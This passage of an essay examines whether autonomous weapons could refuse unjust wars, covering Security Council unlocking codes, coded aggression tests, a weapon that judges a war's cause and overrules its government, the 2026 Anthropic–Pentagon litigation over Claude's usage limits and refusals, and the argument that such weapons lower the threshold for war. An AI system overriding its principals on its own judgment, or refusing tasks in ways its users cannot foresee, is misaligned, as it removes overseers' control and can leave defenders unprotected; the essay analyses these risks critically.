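The obvious candidate to issue the unlocking code is the UN Security Council, which can authorise force under the UN Charter. Its members, who often disagree, would supply the facts, mostly from their own intelligence services. When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the Council voted the next day on a resolution deploring the aggression, and Russia vetoed it. Russia could also have blocked the code, so Ukraine's weapons would have stayed locked during the invasion.

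The Charter avoids this problem for soldiers by letting states defend themselves without asking first. The lock could have the same exception, but then someone has to decide whether a state is defending itself, and Russia also claimed self-defence. If the government using the weapon makes that decision, the outside key no longer restrains that government.

The alternative is to unlock the weapons by default and let the outside body disable them. Defenders could then fight immediately, but so could invaders, and a quick invasion might be over before the body reached a decision. A permanent member of the Security Council could also veto any decision to disable its own weapons.

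McMahan has argued for an impartial international court that would rule on whether wars are just. He wants it mainly for the sake of soldiers. If the court ruled against their side, they could no longer claim ignorance, and they might have a better defence if their government prosecuted them for refusing to fight.

The International Court of Justice has come close to issuing such a ruling in one case. On 16 March 2022, it ordered Russia by thirteen votes to two to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, but Russia kept fighting. The order was fast for a court but still took almost three weeks. Ukraine had brought the case under the Genocide Convention, so the judges ruled on a narrow legal basis and did not decide in general who was in the right.

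If the court had been able to switch off Russia's weapons, Russia could not have ignored it. But no government planning an invasion would fit its aircraft with such a switch, and other governments would worry about hackers and mistaken rulings. A court that advises people faces fewer obstacles. It still needs evidence that governments would rather keep secret, but soldiers, engineers and operators don't need their government's permission to take the court's rulings seriously.

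### A coded test for aggression

A programmer might prefer a rule that the weapon can apply by itself. A starting point in international law is the definition of aggression that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1974. It lists acts such as invasion, bombardment and blockade, and treats the first use of force in breach of the UN Charter as initial evidence of aggression.

A crude version might block the mission if

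F ∧ ¬C ∧ ¬D ∧ ¬S

F means that the mission uses force on another state's territory, C means that the other state's lawful government consents, D means that the mission is part of a defence against an armed attack, and S means that the Security Council has authorised the mission. As in the governor's formula, ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not".

The logic is no harder than the logic that protects hospitals, but reliable inputs are hard to get. Even F, which looks easiest, depends on the army, because the aircraft compares its satellite position with a map the army supplies. An invader that annexes a province can immediately redraw the border on that map, and the aircraft will then treat fighting there as defence, even in a town it has just helped to capture. Governments can also manufacture consent by installing a friendly regime and answering its request for help. They can stage attacks on themselves,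 as Germany did at Gleiwitz in 1939, when SS men posed as Polish saboteurs the night before the invasion.

The programmers also have to decide what the weapon does when a missing input means it cannot confirm that D is true. If it refuses to fight, an enemy can disarm a defender by cutting its communications, but if it fights, an invader can get around the rule by leaving the input blank.

Past wars show how the two designs would differ. In this table, the locked weapons have no exception for self-defence.

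| Whose weapons | Locked until the Security Council authorises force | Coded test for aggression |
|---|---|---|
| The coalition's, driving Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 | Allowed | Allowed |
| NATO's, bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 | Blocked | Blocked |
| The United States', invading Iraq in 2003 | Depends on who interprets earlier resolutions | Depends on who interprets earlier resolutions |
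| Russia's, invading Ukraine in 2022 | Blocked | Blocked, unless Russia enters the facts |
| Ukraine's, resisting that invasion | Blocked | Allowed |

The coded test does better for Ukraine, but it works against Russia only if a clerk in the Russian army is honest. In Kosovo, NATO had no authorisation to intervene and was not repelling an attack on a member. An independent commission later called the intervention illegal but legitimate, because it responded to atrocities against Kosovo Albanians. If the commission was right, a weapon that tests for aggression as the law defines it would have refused to fight a morally justified war.

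A good test could still identify a clearly unjust war, such as an unprovoked invasion across an undisputed border, if the army using it wanted to be stopped. A democracy might want this if it feared what a future leader could do. That leader would need time and willing engineers to remove the test, and some engineers might refuse.

### A weapon that judges the cause

The third design, the nearest equivalent of the human objector, would give the system the evidence and let it decide whether the cause is just. It could recognise that a humanitarian rescue differs from a conquest, or that an annexation is a pretext, even if no programmer had anticipated either case.

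The weapon would also depend on other people for nearly all its information. An aircraft cannot interview refugees or inspect an alleged weapons factory. Most of the evidence would come from its own army's intelligence service, which might have misled the government or been told to mislead the public. If the weapon also used foreign news, the enemy would have a good reason to plant stories there.

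States that disagree about a war would also disagree about the system. Its judgements would depend on how its makers had trained it, so a system trained in one country might classify most of that country's wars as just. If a government's systems classified its war as just, the government would advertise the result as independent confirmation.

Suppose, generously, that the system judges correctly four times in five. If both sides in every war used it, and its mistakes about each side were independent, it would ground only the invader's weapons in 64% of wars, only the defender's in 4%, and both sides' or neither's in the remaining 32%. That would be a great improvement on the present, but a state planning an invasion would not buy the system. If only scrupulous states bought it, it would ground a defender's weapons in one war out of five and never ground the invader's.

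Elected governments have started unjust wars, and a majority vote does not give them a right to a neighbour's province. A weapon that refused to fight such a war would overrule its government, but it might save thousands of people. Soldiers who refuse also overrule their government in a small way, and many people admire them for it.

But when a large part of an army refuses to fight, thousands of citizens have each been persuaded, whereas a fleet of identical machines may refuse because of a single judgement. That judgement may come from a flaw in training or from an employee who altered the training data. Voters can remove a government that misjudges a war, but they have no similar way to remove the machines' values. If the government can change those values quickly on voters' behalf, it can also change them just before an invasion.

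A weapon that can only refuse to fire is less dangerous than one that can take over. Asaro's 2008 paper includes a Lifeboat Foundation scenario in which robots seize control of a nation and another country has to ask whether it has just cause to intervene. Still, an air-defence battery that refuses to fire during an attack can lead to as many deaths as a bomber that should not have flown.

A weapon that can overrule an elected government would be safer for that government's potential victims and more dangerous for the people it is supposed to defend. Whether it would do more good than harm depends on the government and on how well the machine judges wars, and nobody has yet shown that a machine does this better than a parliament. A system that only advised people would avoid much of the risk. Arkin's responsibility advisor already shows operators their orders before a mission, and it could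 also show them a court's ruling on the war if the army agreed to include it.

### Anthropic's two limits

A machine that refuses a war does so because its maker decided in advance that it should. Makers can also refuse more directly, by limiting by contract what a customer may do. In 2026, a dispute over such limits between the AI company Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, reached two American courts.

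Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model that can analyse documents, write software and carry out tasks with little supervision. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and what the parties call lethal autonomous warfare.

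In autumn 2025, the Department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns understandable but gave the company three days to accept.

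Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He said this judgment came from knowledge of how the models fail and was not an attempt to second-guess military operations. Anthropic's argument about surveillance rested partly on reliability and partly on rights, since Amodei thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

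The reliability argument is narrower than most objections to autonomous weapons. Anthropic's stated reason would no longer apply if Claude became reliable enough, whereas Sparrow would object even to a machine that never made a mistake. The argument is about conduct, and Arkin, who supports a moratorium for now, could accept it.

Amodei refused the demand on 26 February, saying the company could not agree "in good conscience". The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label the American government had in practice reserved for threats such as foreign sabotage. He formally did so in March under two statutes.

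### The government's case

The Department rejected a private company's power to set the limit, but it did not say it wanted to do what Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and did not want AI weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to WFMD, a radio station in Maryland.

The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, summarises the principle behind this in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It argues that officials accountable to the president and the public must decide how the country fights, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter an important technology creates a danger even if it does not intend sabotage.

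Under Secretary Emil Michael made the practical case in a four-page memorandum, warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the company wanted a role in approving military decisions. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December 2025 meeting that the Department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, an officer facing incoming missiles would understandably object.

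Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback* quotes the appeals court as saying that this caused "alarm" at the Department and its main contractor, who feared the software might stop working. Amodei told the Department that the company had no objection to that use. The California court could not tell from the evidence whether the executive had been worried about morality, law or Claude's competence.

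### Two courts, two answers

Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech, denied it a fair process and exceeded its powers under the statute. She stressed that the Department was free to choose another supplier.

Her findings undercut much of Michael's memorandum. Once Anthropic has delivered a model to the military, it cannot change the model, shut it down or see what users ask. A new version has to replace the old one entirely, and the Department and its cloud providers test each version before using it. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model and was relying instead on a loss of trust.

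On 25 September, a D.C. Circuit appeals panel upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, reasoned that Anthropic could enforce its contract by training Claude to refuse, so the Department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". He added that restrictions in Claude had already stopped it from doing things that government users asked for.

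Judge Lin had also considered such refusals. The case she described involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after delivery. The appeals judges thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could supply updates.

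The two courts applied different statutes, so both rulings can stand for now. They also emphasised different facts about the technology. Anthropic cannot switch off a model it has already delivered, but it can train the next version to refuse more. Testing would probably catch a model that refused routinely, but it might miss one that refused only in rare situations, and many such situations arise in combat.

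Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress wrote the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to deal with an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that, under the majority's reading, contractors must accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labelled a threat to national security. The majority answered that the statute "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Anthropic's later petition and reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

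Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government urged the full court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not yet decided two days later, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed three major panel rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

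The majority's worry about a system that fails to engage would apply to any weapon designed to refuse wars. It also applies to Arkin's ethical governor, but an army can tolerate the governor because its own officers write the orders and can override the result. The army would have much more reason to fear a limit that an outsider controlled, especially one that depended on the outsider's opinion of the war.

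### What the limits left out

One of Anthropic's limits ruled out a way of fighting, and the other was mainly about what the government may do to its own citizens, so neither concerned whether a war was just. Amodei said the company had never objected to particular military operations and accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said the exceptions he wanted "relate to high-level usage areas", in a statement quoted by NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

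The dispute came to a head just before the United States went to war with Iran. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a March report in the Washington Post that the military was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign there. Anthropic's two limits don't depend on whether that war was just, and they would have applied in the same way to the defence of Alaska.

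The fighting also made the courts more reluctant to interfere. In April, the appeals judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They were unwilling to manage how the Department obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A supplier that objected to the war itself would have had to sue during the fighting, when judges are most inclined to defer.

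The Department's own phrase, "lawful use", comes closer to addressing unjust wars. An aggressive war violates the UN Charter, so using Claude to fight one arguably isn't lawful. But the Department itself would interpret the clause, and governments almost never concede that their wars are illegal. A supplier could ask for a clause naming an outside judge, such as McMahan's court if it existed, but a defence ministry probably wouldn't sign it.

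Suppliers can also refuse the wrong side. In 2022, Elon Musk turned down an emergency request to extend his company's Starlink satellite internet service to Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet. He later said that agreeing would have made the company complicit in a major act of war. He may have sincerely feared escalation, but he refused the country that had been invaded. A company's moral judgment can be as wrong as a soldier's, and its refusal can affect a whole campaign.

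Anthropic's critics could fairly use this example against a supplier that wanted to judge wars. It is a weaker objection to a limit stated before the army signs the contract, because the army then knows what it is buying and can choose another supplier.

### Other suppliers and US policy

Other companies have moved towards the military's position. After thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024.

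OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its published terms allow all lawful purposes but rule out using its models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. That clause forbids only what other rules already forbid, so its effect depends on the Department's policy. Amodei, a rival, dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo quoted by the California court.

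That policy is the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what is appropriate may vary with the weapon and the situation. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. A commander who chooses the area, target type and time limit before launch might meet the directive's standard without seeing any of the targets.

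Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. They ask whether the weapon will work as intended against a realistic enemy and whether its use can comply with the laws of war. Exemptions include supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. The Deputy Secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

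These are sensible questions about a weapon, but none is about the war in which someone will use it. Individual staff have little more room to ask whether that war is just. Google and OpenAI employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, as did a group of Catholic moral theologians, and an engineer who thinks a war is unjust can at least resign. An operator in uniform usually can't resign, and the Department's rules on conscientious objection still cover only people who oppose war in any form. If she objects only to this war, she must launch the aircraft or risk a court martial.

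## Do weapons with ethical rules make war easier to start or defend?

A government that wants to start a war needs soldiers to fight, families to accept that some of them won't come back, and, in a democracy, voters to tolerate it. With an army of machines, it still needs operators, who might refuse, but far fewer people have to risk their lives. So even aircraft that never break a rule about targets could change how often a government goes to war and how many people at home object.

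### The threshold argument

Critics say that autonomous weapons make war easier to start. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that replacing soldiers with machines reduces the initial human losses of waging war, and therefore the political damage. Noel Sharkey calls the body-bag count, meaning a country's own dead, one of the greatest inhibitors of military action. Blanchard and Taddeo (2022), in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, quote him along with Asaro's 2008 paper, which adds that leaders make low casualties a central part of their propaganda when they need to persuade a reluctant public.

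An ethical governor lets those leaders promise that foreign civilians will be safer too. Until recently, it was hard to protect both a country's own forces and foreign civilians. Walsh and Schulzke (2018) explain in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* that pilots who flew higher to avoid enemy fire hit their targets less reliably. Remotely piloted drones largely removed that trade-off, and Walsh and Schulzke worry that making force less risky gives states a stronger incentive to start or continue wars.

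In a standard model of war, states bargain to avoid the costs of fighting. Suppose two governments dispute a province worth 100 to each, the invader has a 60% chance of winning it, and a war would cost each side 20. The invader expects 60 − 20 = 40 from fighting, so it will accept any settlement that gives it at least 40. The defender expects 40 − 20 = 20, so it will give up as much as 80. Both sides prefer any settlement that gives the invader between 40 and 80 to war.

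If autonomous weapons cut the invader's cost to 5, it will demand at least 55. The two sides can still reach a deal, but the defender has to give up more without a shot being fired. War also becomes more likely if the invader is overconfident. An invader that puts its chances at 90% would demand 70 at the old cost, which the defender would still accept, but 85 at the new one, which it would not. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

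Wood (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War*, doubts that fear of casualties restrains governments this much. He argues that the United States could conquer several Caribbean countries almost without loss but is deterred by the economic, political and moral consequences. Strong states do leave most weak neighbours alone most of the time, which supports his view. But his examples include the Dominican Republic, Grenada and Haiti, and American troops landed in all three between 1965 and 1994.

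Wood also argues that Russia has kept fighting in Ukraine despite terrible losses, so sparing its soldiers would hardly make it more aggressive. But this shows only that losses haven't stopped a war Russia had already begun. The threshold argument is about what a government expects before it starts a war, and Wood himself cites analysts who partly attribute the invasion to a belief that Ukraine's government would fall easily.

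### Could machines make a defensive war unjust?

Roff (2015), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Jus ad Bellum Proportionality*, makes the much stronger claim that even a state under unjust attack may not go to war if it plans to fight with autonomous weapons, because the war as a whole would do more harm than its cause could justify. In her example, which should favour the defender, one state threatens another's territory or sovereignty without justification, and the victim would respond with machines alone.

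At first sight the machines look like an obvious improvement, because the defender's soldiers stay safe and most of the harm falls on the aggressor. Roff thinks this impression comes from imagining a war with only one round. The enemy will react, the machines may fail, and the defender may have to send people after all. She therefore adds up the relevant benefits b and the harms h at every stage of the war:

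P = Σ (b(Tᵢ) − h(Tᵢ))

The war is proportionate only if its total benefits are at least as great as its total harms. She follows Hurka in counting only benefits connected with the just cause, but harms of every kind. Suppose the machines bring 10 units of benefit and 4 of harm in the opening battles, but 3 of benefit and 12 of harm afterwards. The opening looks good, with a net benefit of 6, but the war as a whole does a net harm of 3, so it is disproportionate.

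Roff expects the later harms to come partly from hatred. People under attack may conclude that their enemy doesn't think their lives are worth risking a soldier for. She cites evidence that American drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia helped militants recruit. Hatred also makes peace harder to negotiate. According to research she cites, 67 of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended in a negotiated settlement, while two thirds of civil wars ended in surrender or destruction. She thinks wars fought with autonomous weapons would end more like the civil wars. She also expects other states to arm themselves with such weapons, which would make wars easier to fight everywhere.

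She concludes that a defender may have to put its own people in danger before its war can be proportionate. She knows this sounds perverse, but answers that it seems so only to someone who stops counting after the first round. She also admits that her arguments are "conjectural".

Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, replies that justice doesn't require a defender to placate the side in the wrong. Any imbalance in numbers, terrain or tactics can also cause resentment, and nobody thinks a defender must give up a good position on a hill for that reason. This seems right. The drone evidence also fits Roff's case badly, since many of the people who resented those strikes lived in countries that had not invaded anyone. Defending with soldiers would also cause hatred, and more people on the defender's side would die, so Roff needs to show that the machines create enough extra hatred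 to outweigh the lives they save.

Phillips is less convincing about the arms race. He says that states must still try other means before war, and that the states able to build such weapons are large, stable democracies with plenty of oversight. But Russia does not fit that description, and it reportedly sent autonomous robots to Ukraine.

Blanchard and Taddeo, whose work the UK Ministry of Defence sponsored, think Roff's calculation is too uncertain to support an objection, because it depends on wars that nobody can foresee and on how each would affect the next. They borrow Walzer's reply to the Prussian general Moltke, who thought the kindest war was a quick one. Breaking the rules might shorten a war if the enemy doesn't do the same, but no general pattern holds over a series of wars. They add that people on both sides of the debate confuse proportionality, a judgement about a war's purposes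 and harms, with precision, a property of a weapon.

Blanchard and Taddeo also say that if cheap weapons tempt leaders to skip diplomacy, the leaders have violated the principle of last resort, but the principle still holds. That is true, but it doesn't address the concern behind the threshold argument, which is that leaders will violate the principle more often. They grant that this may happen. And if nobody can estimate the long-term harms, a government cannot confidently call its war proportionate either.

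Oddly, Roff's conclusion makes a difference only to the defender, because the invader's war is unjust whatever it fights with. An arms race is a real harm, but a defender that surrenders to an invader's machines also gives other states a reason to buy them.

### Force short of war

Wood thinks autonomous weapons can prevent some wars by giving governments a milder option than sending troops. In 2022, NATO countries wanted to help Ukraine but feared that sending troops would mean war with Russia. Wood suggests sending autonomous weapons instead, which could do nearly as much as troops with less risk of escalation. These weapons could be quite simple. For example, engineers could modify the NLAW anti-tank missile, which soldiers can learn to use in less than a day, so that a soldier fires it roughly towards the enemy and it finds a tank by itself.

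He would also let a threatened state station such weapons about twenty kilometres inside its own border, announce exactly what they will attack, and ensure that nobody can override them. An invader would then know what to expect, as it would with a marked minefield. In the bargaining example, this makes fighting worse for the invader, so the defender can concede less to keep the peace. But if an armoured column came to surrender, nobody could stop the weapons from attacking it.

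Wood accepts that the weapons might make some wars more likely, but he expects these to be almost exclusively humanitarian interventions. In Rwanda in 1994, at least 500,000 people were murdered in about a hundred days. By Wood's account, the United States and the UN stayed out because nineteen American servicemen had died in Somalia the year before. Being able to send machines instead would have removed that obstacle.

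This may be the best reason to want such weapons. But Wood is now relying on the mechanism behind the threshold argument, that governments fight more readily when their own soldiers are safe. He gives little reason to expect that only rescuers will respond this way. Governments also describe conquests as rescues, as Russia did when it claimed to be preventing genocide in eastern Ukraine.

Asaro argued in his 2010 interview that drones gave the United States a kind of military presence in Pakistan that would not otherwise have been possible. Without them, the United States would have needed Pakistan's open consent, an expansion of the Afghan war, or pilots and commandos who risked capture without the rights of prisoners of war. If he is right, the drones made it possible to use force where there might otherwise have been very little, rather than replacing an invasion.

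Asaro also acknowledged that in neighbouring Afghanistan, conventional air strikes and commando raids had killed far more civilians than drones. So a drone strike may well be better than a raid but worse than doing nothing. A government defending its strikes will naturally compare them with an invasion, and critics should ask whether it would otherwise have invaded.

### Surveys about support for force

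Researchers have tested part of the threshold argument by asking people about imaginary military operations. In one experiment, described in a guest post in The American Prospect, participants were noticeably more willing to use force when drones could replace soldiers. Possible civilian deaths reduced support more than any other factor, including possible military deaths. The participants were not a random sample. Walsh and Schulzke, who ran a larger series of experiments with Americans, conclude that drones have had "important but nuanced effects" on support for force.

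Some of this effect may have come from what people assumed about the mission rather than from the safety of the pilots. People who read that a government has chosen drones may infer, for instance, that the mission would be especially dangerous for ground troops. In a later study, *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, McDonald and Walsh (2020) tried to prevent such inferences by leading participants in three experiments to believe that the weather had determined the choice. Support for military action was then no different for drones and for ground troops.

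These studies concern drones that a person flies from a distance. Autonomous weapons might meet more resistance. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. People who saw AI as beneficial and people with more hawkish views supported military AI more overall. If this unease about autonomous weapons lasts, a government that sends them may lose fewer soldiers but also lose some public support.

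However, the people in charge might face less blame for mistakes. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three experiments with a representative sample of Americans and found that people blamed a drone's operator less for civilian deaths as the machine became more autonomous. Rosendorf and colleagues found no such drop in their 2022 experiment, so it is unclear how much autonomy reduces blame.

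*What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*, from the Irregular Warfare Initiative, reports that the public is more comfortable with force that seems precise and limited, which encourages states to use it in conflicts short of major war. But a study by Walsh (abstract posted by beSpacific, 2013) found that precision weapons made people less tolerant of attacks that killed civilians, apparently because they expected better. So a government that advertises its weapons as ethical may win support at the start, then lose more support than it otherwise would when a strike kills civilians, provided the public finds out.

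None of this shows that autonomous weapons cause wars. Most of the experiments tested Americans' views of single operations, often against militants, and not of invading a neighbour. A dictator may not care about public opinion. The evidence makes the threshold argument plausible for democracies choosing limited strikes, but it has little bearing on wars of conquest.

### Clean wars that do not end

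The threshold argument is mostly about the attacker's own losses, but Samuel Moyn, a legal historian, is more concerned with the promise to behave well. In *Humane* (2021), he argues that making war more humane helped make it endless. His main example is the American war on terror. After photographs of abuse at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq appeared in 2004, Americans argued a great deal about how their country treated prisoners, and Moyn thinks this drew attention away from whether it should be fighting at all. President Obama banned torture and relied heavily on drones. In 2013, he required near-certainty that strikes outside active war zones would not harm civilians. Moyn thinks this restraint made it easier for the public to tolerate a war with no clear limits in time or place.

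The worry is much older than drones. In Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, which Moyn discusses, Prince Andrei says before the battle of Borodino that armies should take no prisoners, because people would then fight only for something worth dying for. Moyn doesn't agree that armies should be more brutal, but he fears that people who succeed in humanising a war stop trying to end it.

Moyn's history is suggestive, but it is hard to separate the effect of restraint from the other things that kept the war going. Americans feared another terrorist attack, there was no draft, and few knew anyone who was fighting. The timing of the strikes also complicates his argument. American strikes in Pakistan peaked in 2010, before the near-certainty rule, and strikes in Yemen and Somalia rose in 2017, when the Trump administration loosened the restrictions. Moyn could answer that he is explaining why the public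 tolerated the war for so long, not how many strikes the government carried out each year.

Asaro reaches a similar view for a different reason. He argues that ethical robots would not make a war ethical because the critical issues are "systemic". A drone may kill fewer civilians than a commando raid, but Asaro would also ask whether the raids are a good strategy. He points out that Dutch forces in Afghanistan had adopted a strategy based on community policing. An engineer who improves the drone has no reason to consider that option, because it doesn't involve a drone.

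### The Geneva Conventions

The obvious reply to Moyn and Asaro is that their reasoning would also count against the Geneva Conventions. Those treaties protect wounded soldiers, prisoners and civilians in both just and unjust wars, and almost nobody wants to abolish them on the grounds that they make war less horrible. Wood similarly says the threshold argument would count against body armour and field medics. Florence Nightingale raised such an objection to voluntary relief societies in the 1860s, fearing they would make war easier by relieving governments of their duty to care for the wounded. But few people today would deny a wounded soldier care in order to discourage his government from going to war.

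The strength of this reply depends on how much the rules reduce deaths. If they reduce the deaths in each war by a share r, wars must become 1/(1 − r) times as frequent for total deaths to return to their old level. In the earlier example of an invasion that would kill 10,000 people with atrocities and 2,000 without them, r is 0.8, so such wars would have to become five times as common. Nobody has shown that humanitarian rules increase the number of wars by anywhere near that much. But if a weapon reduces deaths by only a fifth, a 25% rise in the number of wars cancels the gain. Counting deaths also leaves out the other wrongs of a conquest, such as the loss of a country's independence.

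The reply is also a better defense of the rules than of the weapon. The Geneva Conventions restrain armies without giving them a new way to attack. An autonomous aircraft with an ethical governor also restrains an army, but it lets the army attack without risking a crew. The army could get the restraint alone by fitting similar software to crewed aircraft. So someone can support every rule in the governor, for the same reasons they support the Conventions, and still think the aircraft makes invasion too easy.

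### A rule or a label?

Moyn's worry remains, because a government can use even a good rule to win consent for a bad war. The same rule can both reduce harm and make the war look ethical, so looking at what happens when the rule becomes inconvenient is more useful than asking whether the government is sincere.

If the governor's rules reduce harm, its records should show some attacks that it blocked and the army then abandoned. If the army shelled the same targets an hour later, or if commanders raised the necessity scores until the attacks passed, the rules saved very few people. The number of civilian deaths also depends on who is counted as a civilian. In 2012, the New York Times reported that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved them innocent. Under such a definition, the official number of civilian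 deaths can fall even if the same people die. Investigators from outside the army would need to check both the records and the bodies.

It would also help to know when officials mention the rule. The governor is at least relevant to a question about a bombed hospital. But a minister who cites it when asked why the country is invading its neighbour is using it as a label, because nothing in it bears on that question.

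A survey experiment could measure how calling weapons "ethical" affects support for a war. Researchers could describe the same invasion to three groups. The first would read nothing about the weapons or the expected deaths, the second would read a forecast of 2,000 deaths, and the third would read the same forecast and be told that the army uses "ethical" weapons. Any difference in support between the last two groups would come from the label, since the expected harm is the same. The researchers could then repeat the experiment with a defensive war. If the label raised support for the invasion as much as for the defence, that would be good evidence for Moyn's worry. It would be a reason to stop using the word "ethical" in arguments about the war, but not a reason to delete the rule about hospitals.
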